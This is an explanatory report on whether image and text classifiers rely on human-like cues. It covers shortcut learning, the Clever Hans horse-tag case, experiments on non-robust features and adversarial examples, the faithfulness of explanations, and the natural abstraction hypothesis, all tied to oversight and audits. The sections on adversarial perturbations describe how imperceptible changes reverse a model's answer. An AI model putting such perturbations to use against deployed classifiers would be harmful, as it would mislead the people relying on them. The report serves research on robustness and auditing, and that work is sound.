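# Do Machine-Learned Models Use the Same Cues as People, and What Follows for Oversight?

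## What a cue is and how to tell which ones a model uses

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a tissue scan, to one of a fixed set of categories. A machine-learned classifier learns its rule from examples rather than having it written by hand. Developers collect the examples, label each with the right answer, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its answers match the labels as often as possible. A cue is any pattern in the input that a person or a model relies on to reach an answer, such as the outline of a horse or the word "not" in a sentence. The formal counterpart of a cue is a feature, a function that turns an input into a number the model can use.

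During training, a loss function measures how far the model's answers are from the labels, and an optimiser changes the parameters step by step to lower the average loss. Developers then measure accuracy on a test set of examples held back at random from the same collection. Neither step specifies the cue the developers had in mind, and often more than one cue is enough to score well on both.

### Several rules for the same data

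*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy task in which networks learned to tell stars from moons on a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels. In the 4,000 training images, every star was in the top right or bottom left quarter, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. A network could classify all of these images correctly using at least three cues: shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. Test images from the same collection can't be used to tell which cue a network learned, because all of them still work there. The researchers therefore made 2,000 new images with the shapes placed anywhere on the canvas. A fully connected network, in which every unit of the first layer receives every pixel, fell from 100% in training to 51.0% on the new images, about chance, because it had learned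 position. A convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image and here averaged the results over all positions, scored 100% on both sets. It therefore didn't rely on position, but it could have used either shape or the number of white pixels.

Position in this task is a shortcut, meaning a cue that works on the training and test data but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a stricter, probabilistic definition that divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, and in deployment it carries none. A model that relies on the spurious part has learned a shortcut. The definition fits a dermatology example in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour,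 Heller and colleagues, 2020), where a network relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious skin lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate possible model of that data has to use the ink. The stars and moons fall outside the definition because shape alone determines the label, so position adds no information. The network used position even though it could have learned the intended rule without losing accuracy.

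D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. They found that training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training, could produce models with different shortcuts. These models behaved differently under new conditions.

Networks have fairly stable preferences among cues, even when the training data gives no reason to favour one. *Shortcuts*, an essay in The Gradient by three of the researchers behind the toy task, concludes that nobody has reason to expect a network to prefer position or shape, since both solve the task. That is right only as a statement about the data. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on simple drawings in which colour, scale, shape and orientation all predicted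 the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on images whose cues pointed to different labels. A small blue triangle might belong to class 1 by its size, class 2 by its shape and class 3 by its colour, so the network's answer showed which cue it was using. Across three network designs, with ten random starts each, the networks relied on colour far more than on any other cue. In two of the designs, the answers agreed with the other cues no more often than chance. On photographs of faces, the networks favoured ethnicity over gender and age.

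Their explanation is that training is more likely to find a simple rule, because far more parameter settings implement rules with a short description than rules with a long one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts from how easily a network can extract it, and describes networks that over-rely on the easier feature even where it predicts less well. How easy a feature is to extract depends on the network and the data. People may find a cue that a network extracts easily obvious, as with colour, or be unable to see it at all.

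### Four kinds of non-human cue

A non-human cue is one that helps a model predict but that people do not use, because they cannot perceive it, have not noticed it or have no concept for it. Non-human cues and shortcuts only partly overlap. The grass behind a cow is a shortcut that anybody can see, and a cue that no person uses may still work in new conditions.

Some non-human cues are artefacts of data collection. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examines a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag, and the classifier recognised horses largely by the tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the competition that used these photographs had overlooked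 the tags for years. Once someone has found such a cue, overseers can deal with it easily, because everyone understands what is wrong and developers can crop out the tag and retrain. Finding the cue is harder, since hardly anyone looks through ten thousand pictures.

Other cues are patterns in the images themselves that are too faint for people to perceive. Geirhos and colleagues mention that networks use high-frequency patterns, very fine variation from pixel to pixel, which are almost invisible to the human eye. Even an overseer who knows where to look cannot check by eye whether a decision relied on such a pattern, and somebody can alter the pattern without anyone noticing. An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that people see no difference, yet the model changes its answer. Geirhos and colleagues attribute such failures at least partly to changes in highly predictive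 patterns that people cannot see. Researchers call a predictive feature robust if it survives small deliberate changes to the input, and non-robust if such changes can reverse it. Adversarial training tries to remove the dependence on non-robust features by repeatedly searching for a small alteration that misleads the current model, then training the model to give the original label to the altered input.

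A real pattern may also be plainly visible and still be missed in routine practice. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) developed a model on tissue slides from 3,652 patients to predict who would die of colorectal cancer. Age, sex and the features that pathologists routinely record explained only 18% of the variation in its risk scores. The researchers then sorted small image patches into 200 groups by visual similarity. The group most strongly tied to high risk showed small clusters of poorly differentiated tumour cells next to fat, and annotators could identify it with 87.0 to 95.5% accuracy. In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning-Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, by L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), pathologists learned to score the pattern, and their scores separated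 patients by risk in independent data. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* points out that other pathologists had meanwhile described a very similar pattern without any model. People can check a cue like this case by case and test its value without the model.

Distinctions for which people have no concept are the hardest to illustrate. Geirhos and colleagues reproduce pairs of images that various networks put in the same category, although people see hardly anything in common between them. The images that networks label "guitar" with high certainty include abstract patterns and others that resemble white noise. Different networks agree on some of these groupings, so the groupings are probably not accidental, but the examples don't show whether they follow anything real in the world. An overseer has no word for the cue and no picture that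 conveys it, and so can only test how the model behaves or try to form a new concept.

Accuracy on held-out data can be equally high in all these cases, and a wrong guess about the kind of cue causes problems. A hospital that dismissed the tumour cells beside fat as an artefact would lose useful information about its patients. If it instead mistook a scanner's label for a biological discovery, the mistake would become apparent when the model was used at another hospital.

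### Three ways to find a model's cues

Good performance does not reveal which cue an animal or a machine used. Geirhos and colleagues recount a story about laboratory rats that seemed to tell apart subtle colours in a maze, which was surprising given rats' limited colour vision. By controlling for odour, the experimenters found that the rats were smelling the paint.

The same method can be applied to a model by changing the input and watching the output. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends testing the model on samples where the candidate cues disagree and scoring its answers against each cue in turn. Accuracy will be high for the cue it learned and near chance for the rest. Single images can also be edited. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of horse pictures, the classifier's confidence dropped sharply, and when they pasted the tag onto a photograph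 of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse". Such edits show that the model relies on a cue, which a correlation in the data does not. *UNMASK* (2026), on text classifiers, treats correlation and reliance separately because a model may exploit only some of the misleading correlations in its training data. The method's weakness is that somebody must first think of the cue. In the face experiment of Scimeca and colleagues, ethnicity, gender and age together failed to account for the networks' perfect scores, so the networks probably also used a cue that nobody had labelled.

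An attribution map is a picture that marks how much each part of an input contributed to a model's answer, and making one requires no prior guess about the cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer until it is fully divided among the pixels. For the classifier that relied on tags, the map highlighted the lower left corner of the picture; for a neural network trained on the same photographs, it highlighted the horse and rider. The team also used a program to group the maps for whole categories. This showed that the neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the uniform blue padding at the image borders, which the team had missed when inspecting the maps themselves. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) extends the idea to sound by looking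 for concepts that recur across many explanations. In a test with planted correlations, the method clearly named three of the four shortcuts that models had learned, described the other only vaguely, and raised no false alarms. Maps mark a place, but the viewer must still work out what about that place mattered, and some maps mislead.

The remaining approach is to look inside the network. A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a model encodes something about its input, and researchers search this activity for directions or groups that correspond to a cue. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) does this for a widely used image network that recognises cartons partly by watermarks in Chinese characters. Carton pictures in the training set also often show a web domain or a time stamp in the bottom right corner, but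 the network is unlikely to use these because that corner is usually cropped out when images are prepared. Wulczyn and colleagues also used representations, but took them from a second model, trained to judge image similarity. Their 200 groups of patches are clusters in that model's internal activity. Together the groups explained 73 to 80% of the variation in the cancer model's scores, and the rest has no description yet. A person still had to look at each important group and say what it showed.

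### Plausible and faithful explanations

All of these methods produce explanations, and people tend to accept an explanation that makes sense to them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls this quality plausibility and distinguishes it from faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model used, whether or not it makes sense to people.

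Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that explains a model's answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. An explanation can therefore be plausible and useful but false. They worry most about settings such as a court, where a judge might read a prediction of reoffending alongside a convincing account of reasons the model never used. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that a true explanation can also seem implausible. In the horse classifier's case, cutting out the tag confirmed that the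 model relied on a corner of the picture with no horse in it, although a map highlighting that corner looks faulty.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness because anyone able to judge would already understand the model and need no explanation. A common alternative is to erase the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and see whether the answer changes. This test assumes that the parts contribute independently of each other. Since every explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful at all. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem,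 because different tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and the model.

### Expectation and oversight

Disagreements about non-human cues often mix two questions. The first is which cues people should expect models to use, and whether those cues will move closer to human ones as models improve. This question is about training, and the evidence for it is the human alignment of cues, which is the measured agreement between the cues a model uses and those people use. It does not measure the model's goals. The second is what people need to know about a model's cues to oversee it, that is, to detect, correct or stop its wrong decisions. The answer depends as much on the people, their tools and the stakes as on the model.

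People's expectations about which cues models use don't determine how much oversight they think is needed. Someone who expects cancer models to rely on patterns that no pathologist can name may still think careful records of patient outcomes are enough to catch the errors. Another person may expect models to arrive at human concepts but insist on an audit, an examination of what a model learned and where it will fail, before a hospital buys one. In medicine, as Geirhos and colleagues remark, the goal may also be to do better than people rather than to agree with them. A model limited to the cues that doctors already use would have missed the tumour cells beside the fat.

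## The view that training gives no reason to prefer human cues

Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it gives no more reason to use a tail or ears than any other pattern that predicts the class equally well, including patterns people cannot see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known case for this view. Most earlier researchers had treated adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier err, as faults. They thought, for instance, that the network had fitted accidents of its training data, or that the sheer number of pixels made some errors unavoidable. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the small alteration often changes a pattern that really does predict the class.

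Mądry illustrates this view in *Are All Features Created Equal?* with slides that replace photographs of dogs and cats with meaningless images, and their labels with the made-up words "tap" and "toc". A person asked to sort taps from tocs would not know which differences mattered, and a network is in the same position with dogs and cats. Mądry calls the human and network ways of telling the animals apart equally valid, and sees no reason for a model to favour the human way.

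On this view, networks can still have preferences, such as the one for colour that Scimeca and colleagues found, but nothing in the training objective makes those preferences more like human ones.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f has the value f(x) for an input x, and they rescale these values to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. They write E for the average over the data.

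- A feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0. It tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other.
- A useful feature is robustly useful if E[inf y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0. Here δ is an alteration from a permitted set Δ(x), and "inf" selects the most damaging alteration for each input.
- A feature is useful but non-robust if its ρ is clearly above zero and no γ ≥ 0 satisfies the second condition. An attacker can then reverse its connection with the label.

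A classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and outputs the sign of the total: C(x) = sgn(b + Σ w_f · f(x)). The simplest loss is the average of −y times that total, where y is the true label. A feature therefore lowers the loss in proportion to its usefulness, and the formula has no term for robustness.

These definitions don't refer to people. Human perception matters because researchers limit the permitted set to alterations too small for people to notice. Even so, people may not use a robust feature themselves. In the task with stars and moons, for example, the position of the shape is robust because no faint change to the pixels moves a star into another quarter of the canvas.

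### Training on images that look mislabelled

The main experiment by Ilyas and colleagues tests whether such faint patterns are useful on their own. It uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes.

1. They trained an ordinary convolutional network on the original photographs.
2. For each training image they picked a target class, then searched for a small alteration that made the network assign the image to that class. The search took 100 steps and kept the whole change within a Euclidean length of 0.5. Spread evenly over the image, that is less than 1% of the brightness range for each value.
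3. They labelled the altered image with the target class. A picture that anyone would call a bird could go into the new training set as a "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

The researchers made two versions of the training set. In the first, they picked each picture's target class at random, so its visible content was almost useless for predicting its label. In the second, they gave each original class a fixed target, so every bird was labelled "cat" and every deer "dog". Visible content then predicts the training labels perfectly, but a network that learns to rely on it will misclassify the test photographs. They repeated the experiment on restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects.

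| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11% on restricted ImageNet. The new networks had learned to recognise cats from pictures in which no person could see a cat. As a check, the team also made the alterations using an adversarially trained network, whose answers seldom change when an image is altered slightly. Networks trained on those images reached only 25.2% accuracy with random labels and 5.8% with fixed ones.

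The weakness of the random version is that a network could still learn ordinary visible features from it. Suppose a visible feature has the value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels break its connection with the label, but pushing every picture labelled "cat" slightly towards the cat end restores a faint connection. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect by training a linear classifier on ten features whose robustness he could verify mathematically. After training on the random version of CIFAR-10, it classified 23.5% of the test photographs correctly, so visible patterns may account for a good part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares his figure with 88%, which matches the result for restricted ImageNet.) After training on the fixed version it reached only 6.81%, worse than guessing, which makes the fixed version the better evidence. In *Discussion and Author Responses*,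 a reply to comments in the online journal Distill, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain that they designed the fixed version partly to rule out such leakage.

The fixed version also tests which kind of pattern a network relies on more, because both kinds predict the training labels. A network that has learned the faint patterns gives the correct label on an ordinary photograph, and one that has learned the visible content gives the target label. The network trained by Ilyas and colleagues gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the target label 16.2%. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, repeated the experiment with a smaller network and larger changes to the images. When he limited the Euclidean length of the change, the network gave the correct label more often than the target label (33.2% to 27.3%). When he instead limited the change to each pixel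 value, it gave the target label more often (40.4% to 23.7%). In a replication by Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, networks gave the correct label 62.0% of the time when trained with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones. Networks can clearly learn to classify from the faint patterns, but they don't always rely on them more than on the visible content.

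Two commentators also objected to the definitions. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that blending a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, although all its predictive value comes from the robust part. Nakkiran considers the definition vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that gives the same values on all the data. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their framework permits such blends, but reply that the experiment rules them out as an explanation. An alteration would reverse only the useless part of a blend, so a network trained on the fixed version would connect the predictive part with the wrong label and fail on the test photographs. This answer is convincing for these data sets, but it means that the case for useful non-robust features depends more on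 the experiment than on the formal definition.

### Removing the faint patterns from the data

If ordinary networks are easy to mislead because their training data contain faint predictive patterns, removing those patterns should make them harder to mislead. Ilyas and colleagues tried this by building a "robustified" training set. For each training image, they recorded an adversarially trained network's representation, meaning the activity in its last layer before the answer. They then altered a different, randomly chosen image until the network's representation of it was as close as possible to the recorded one, and gave the altered image the training image's label. Because the randomly chosen image had no connection with that label, only the features that the adversarially trained network uses should predict it.

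A network trained in the ordinary way on the robustified images classified 85.4% of normal CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and 48.2% when an attacker could make changes of length up to 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.25% and 4.49%. Training on a comparison set, made by the same procedure but from an ordinary network, gave 87.68% and 0.82%, so the procedure itself does not produce the resistance to attack. The training method was the same in all three cases, so it is hard to blame the method alone for the weakness of ordinary networks.

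The patterns are difficult to remove completely. Adversarial training on the original images gave 82.48% accuracy under the same attack, far more than training on the robustified set. Crawford and colleagues found a wider gap under a stronger attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. Accuracy was 61.6% after adversarial training and 2.0% after ordinary training on robustified images. Most of the successful attacks on the network trained on robustified images exploited predictive patterns, so non-robust features had returned. Developers who clean a data set therefore can't assume that a network trained on it will learn only the cues they meant to leave in.

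Ilyas and colleagues also analyse an exactly solvable case. Two classes follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives great weight to directions in which the data vary little, even if the classes differ only slightly there. A change in such a direction can therefore reverse the answer even when it is tiny in Euclidean distance. In this model, vulnerability is a mismatch between the Euclidean distance that limits the attacker and the distance implied by the data's covariance. Adversarial training brings the two measures closer by treating those directions as noisier than they are. Ilyas and colleagues regard this as a preference that people impose on the model, and in some cases it reduces accuracy.

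### Ten thousand faint cues

Ilyas and colleagues conclude from these results that no explanation of a model can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as the model relies on non-robust features. A method that cleans up an attribution map until it shows a dog's ears may be hiding other patterns that the network used. Mădry infers that developers must address interpretability during training, because explaining a finished model comes too late.

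The following example adapts a setting from Tsipras and colleagues (2018), whom Goh credits with the idea that many weak features can add up to one useful feature if they are sufficiently uncorrelated. The numbers and arithmetic are this report's own. Suppose a classifier has to separate two equally common classes. One visible cue indicates the right class 90% of the time. There are also 10,000 faint cues, independent of one another within each class. Each is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted 0.02 from zero towards the true class, so a single faint cue is right 50.8% of the time.

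The sum of all the faint cues has a mean of 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 towards the true class. Its standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of cues, so it is √10,000 × 1 = 100. The mean is therefore two standard deviations from zero, and the sum has the correct sign 97.7% of the time. By the definition above, the rescaled sum has a usefulness of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the visible cue. An optimal classifier using all the cues would be right 98.8% of the time, so adding the visible cue to the faint ones would improve accuracy by only about one percentage point.

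If someone shifts each faint cue by 0.04, a twenty-fifth of its standard deviation, in the wrong direction, the mean of the sum moves from 200 to −200. The sum then has the right sign only 2.3% of the time. The visible cue has not changed, so a person still sees the same object.

The unaltered classifier is just as hard to explain. Any 100 of the faint cues have a combined mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 10, so alone they give the right answer 57.9% of the time. Matching the visible cue takes about 4,100 of them. A short list of cues therefore can't explain why the classifier is right so often, and an explanation that names only the visible cue describes one that the classifier would be almost as accurate without.

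The example depends heavily on the cues being independent. If every pair of faint cues had a correlation of 0.01 within each class, all 10,000 together would be right only about 57.9% of the time, no better than 100 independent ones. The example shows that faint cues can outweigh a visible one, but patterns in real photographs are certainly correlated to some degree, so only experiments can show whether this happens in practice.

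It also shows a limit to the conclusion about explanations. One sentence can describe this classifier faithfully: it adds 10,000 numbers and checks the sign of the total. People can understand that rule and run it on a computer, although they cannot see in the input what the rule measures. Ilyas and colleagues have good grounds for saying that a faithful explanation cannot consist only of cues people already recognise, but their experiments did not test whether people could learn to work with other kinds of explanation.

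### Adversarial examples without a useful cue

Some adversarial examples involve no predictive pattern. Nakkiran trained eleven networks that differed only in their random starting points, then looked for alterations that misled one of them while the other ten kept giving the right answer. Ordinary adversarial examples made for that one network also misled a newly trained network in the same way 82.5% of the time, compared with 1.7% for his. When he used his examples in the relabelling experiment with fixed targets, the network trained on them gave the correct label on only 2.8% of ordinary photographs and the target label on 70.8%. It had learned only the visible content, because the alterations contained no pattern worth learning.

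His second demonstration uses images that are entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple brightness rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But after a network had trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The weakness came from memorising the wrong labels, and the images contained no faint but useful pattern for the network to learn.

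Engstrom and colleagues accept these results and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, although the title of their original paper suggests it. Their argument requires only that some do. If useful non-robust features exist, fixing every fault in a network will not stop it from relying on them. They add that some kinds of network may not learn the useful features in the data. Nakkiran's result supports their explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which is that the networks have learned the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues had originally trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and the designs that learned most from them were also misled most often by adversarial examples made for another network.

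Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each type is. They attacked one network and compared how four others, trained identically from different random starts, responded to the original and altered images. If the four hardly changed their outputs, they classed the example as an "adversarial bug", a blind spot of that particular network. Large changes meant that the attack had altered a pattern that all the networks relied on. On CIFAR-10, using the loosest of three cut-offs, bugs made up 64.3% of successful attacks on an ordinary network when each pixel value could change by at most 1/255 of its range. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. With the strictest cut-off, the first figure is 23.1%, so the exact proportions depend on the cut-off, but the share falls as larger pixel changes are allowed whichever cut-off is used.

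Bugs are also less stable. The team took examples made with Nakkiran's method and applied the same small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training. About 86% returned to their original label, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong label about 95% of the time. The main measure has a gap, because it would count a predictive pattern as a bug if only the attacked network had learned it. The distinction is still useful in an audit, because a tiny alteration that changes a model's answer does not prove that the model relies on a hidden, useful cue. The auditor can learn more by trying the same alteration on retrained copies.

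### How foreign the faint patterns are

A pattern that looks like noise may still be part of something people recognise. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many non-robust features respond to small details of larger, visible patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to separate statistical quirks of the data set. To test this, the researchers trained networks on relabelled adversarial images, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and evaluated them on robustified photographs, in which only robust features should predict the class. If the faint patterns were unrelated to the visible ones, these networks should have done no better than chance.

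The networks trained with random labels scored between 21.4% and 23.4% on the robustified CIFAR-10 photographs, where guessing gives 10%. Leakage of the kind Goh measured could explain some of that. The stricter test uses networks trained with fixed labels, for which the visible content points to the wrong class. They scored between 11.1% and 14.3% on CIFAR-10, and between 21.8% and 24.4% on nine classes of ImageNet, where guessing gives about 11%. The evidence is thin for CIFAR-10 and considerably better for ImageNet. It also depends on the robustified photographs containing no separate faint patterns of their own, which is less certain now that Crawford and colleagues have found that non-robust features return after training on such images. They take this as support for the idea that the two kinds of feature are entangled.

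If Springer and colleagues are right, the conflict between faithful and meaningful explanations is milder than it first seemed. An explanation that points to a cat's whiskers would be incomplete, because it leaves out the fine detail the network responds to, but it would still direct people to the relevant part of the animal.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, raise a different doubt, about whether the faint patterns are useful for anything except assigning labels. They used classifiers trained with labels to make robust and non-robust versions of two image sets. They then trained networks on each version with methods that need no labels: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. To measure what each network had learned, they put a simple classifier on top of its representation and compared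 the accuracy with that from training on normal images. On Tiny-ImageNet, the non-robust images gave 0.645 of the normal accuracy with labelled training but 0.141 with noise removal. The robust images gave 0.880 and 0.861. On CIFAR-10, the worst result across all the methods was 0.307 for non-robust images and 0.791 for robust ones.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that somebody plants in training data to trigger a chosen answer. The comparison goes too far in one respect, because a planted pattern doesn't help a network classify untouched photographs, and the networks in the relabelling experiment could classify them. The faint patterns also came from classifiers trained with labels, so the other methods may rely on faint patterns of their own that this test would miss. The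 disagreement is partly about what "useful" should mean. Someone overseeing a classifier needs to know which cues it uses, including those that work only for classification. For a scientist who hopes to learn something about the world from the network, poor performance under every other method is a bad sign.

### Artefacts and the riddle of induction

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) addresses that second concern. Buckner, a philosopher, connects non-robust features with a puzzle that Nelson Goodman posed about learning from experience. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald found so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", yet everyone expects emeralds to be green after that date too. Goodman could find no better reason for this than that "green" is entrenched in our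 practices. W. V. Quine replied that evolution had shaped people's sense of which things are alike, because tracking some similarities helped their ancestors survive.

Like Goodman's puzzle, Mądry's claim about dogs and cats implies that the data alone do not single out the human categories. Quine's reply gives people some reason to trust their own categories, but it does not show that other categories would fail. Buckner thinks other categories might do better in fields where evolution gave people no practice. His example is protein folding, where the AI system AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins at its first competition. He speculates that such systems may succeed by detecting complex patterns spread across the whole protein chain, comparable to the faint patterns in photographs.

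However, a pattern that predicts well may still not be real. Buckner argues that the usual choice between signal and noise leaves out artefacts, which are by-products of the way a method processes its input. (The source tag on the horse pictures was an artefact in a different sense, since it came from data collection.) A lens flare in a photograph reveals where the light source is, so it is not noise, but nobody in the scene could have seen it, and its appearance depends on the lens. Non-robust features might be like this, or they might equally be like the plumage of certain birds, which looks plain to people but has strong contrasts for birds with an extra type of colour receptor. A pattern that people cannot see is therefore not necessarily an artefact. Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on purpose, since a film director may add lens flares deliberately as part of the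 picture.

Buckner proposes that researchers classify these features and trace which design choices produce them, check whether different methods find the same ones, and test whether changing a feature has the expected effects in the world. The later experiments provide some evidence on whether different methods find the same features. Networks with different designs and random starts share many of the faint patterns, which suggests that the patterns are not accidents of a single network. But the poor results with other training methods suggest that they may be artefacts of training with labels. As Buckner warns, it is hard to know which aspects of a method to vary until researchers understand how the artefacts arise.

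Changing the feature is a stronger test in science than in photography. If altering a pattern in a protein chain produced the fold that the model predicted, the pattern would very probably be real. Editing a photograph does not change the dog, whether the edit erases a faint pattern or paints over the ears. For an image classifier, the practical difference between these cues appears when somebody replaces the camera or the image-preparation software, because a cue that depends on the old equipment may stop working.

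## The view that capable models converge on human concepts

Several researchers expect capable models to end up with much the same concepts as people because both learn from the same world. They can accept Mądry's point that the training objective does not favour human categories, because they think the world itself favours some categories over others.

The case for convergence starts from limited capacity. No brain or network can store everything about its surroundings, so each has to discard nearly all the detail, and most ways of doing so leave a useless summary. A mouse running from a cat needs to track the cat's position and direction but not each of its hairs, and the same is true of a dog chasing the cat. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who give the mouse example in a critical review posted on the forum LessWrong in 2023, also cite biological evidence that neurons responding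 to lines at one particular angle occur in fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques.

The view is mainly about concepts, the categories and quantities a system tracks, rather than the cues it uses to detect them. Two systems may share the concept "cat" while one detects cats by their whiskers and the other by fine pixel patterns, so agreement on concepts does not guarantee agreement on cues.

### Information that survives distance

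John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), consists of three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third is that a wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, will learn approximately the same summaries.

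The proposed mechanism is that noise and chaos destroy most information as it spreads. When balls bounce around in a box, a tiny uncertainty about their starting positions grows with every collision, until nobody can predict where any ball is. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so any observer can still use them.

Wentworth's telephone theorem states part of this mathematically. Let X₀ be the state of a system, and let X₁, X₂ and so on be successive layers of its surroundings, each of which affects only the next. The information that a layer carries about X₀ cannot increase along the chain:

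I(X₀; X₁) ≥ I(X₀; X₂) ≥ I(X₀; X₃) ≥ … ≥ 0

Because a quantity that never rises and cannot go below zero must level off, the information remaining far along the chain passes from layer to layer almost without loss. Wentworth later proposed that natural abstractions depend only on redundant information, which an observer can recover from many separate parts of a system. For example, an observer can measure how fast a whole gear is turning from any small patch of it, but cannot determine the motion of one particular atom from a distant patch.

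Chan, Lang and Jenner think abstractions are clearly natural in some sense, but find large gaps in the theory. The theorems concern infinite limits, whereas real learners deal with finite systems. The theorems also don't describe how a mind encodes an abstraction, which a researcher looking inside a network would need to know. The definitions depend on how somebody divides the world into variables. Almost two years after Wentworth announced the project, no major experiment had tested what he calls an empirical claim.

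Wentworth accepted most of this. On the choice of variables, he replied that physical influences are local, which makes some divisions of the world much more reasonable than others. One critic was not persuaded, because physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass, a variable that combines all of them.

Human concepts also vary more than the hypothesis might suggest. One commenter on Wentworth's post describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a third "reference" island and track its position against the stars as they sail between two others. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it is sometimes imaginary. Another commenter accepts that useful abstractions exist, but not the stronger claim that each phenomenon has a unique one. Wentworth answers that natural abstractions are distinct from one another, so two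 minds that use nearly the same one use exactly the same one, but not every mind uses all of them. For example, people who have never encountered snow have no concept of it. This answer makes the hypothesis easier to defend, but it also allows a model to use a natural concept that its overseers have not yet learned.

Redundancy does not distinguish the cues people use from other cues either. In the earlier example with 10,000 faint cues, any 5,000 of them give the right class 92.1% of the time. The class is therefore highly redundant information, and a network that adds up faint cues detects the same abstraction as a person who looks at the visible cue.

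### Similar features in different networks

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues looked for shared concepts inside trained networks and proposed the universality claim, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A circuit is a group of connected features that carries out part of a network's computation. They presented the claim as speculative, and their examples included curve detectors that recur in several image networks. These detectors probably recur because the outlines of most objects consist of edges and curves, so detecting them helps any network that has to recognise many objects.

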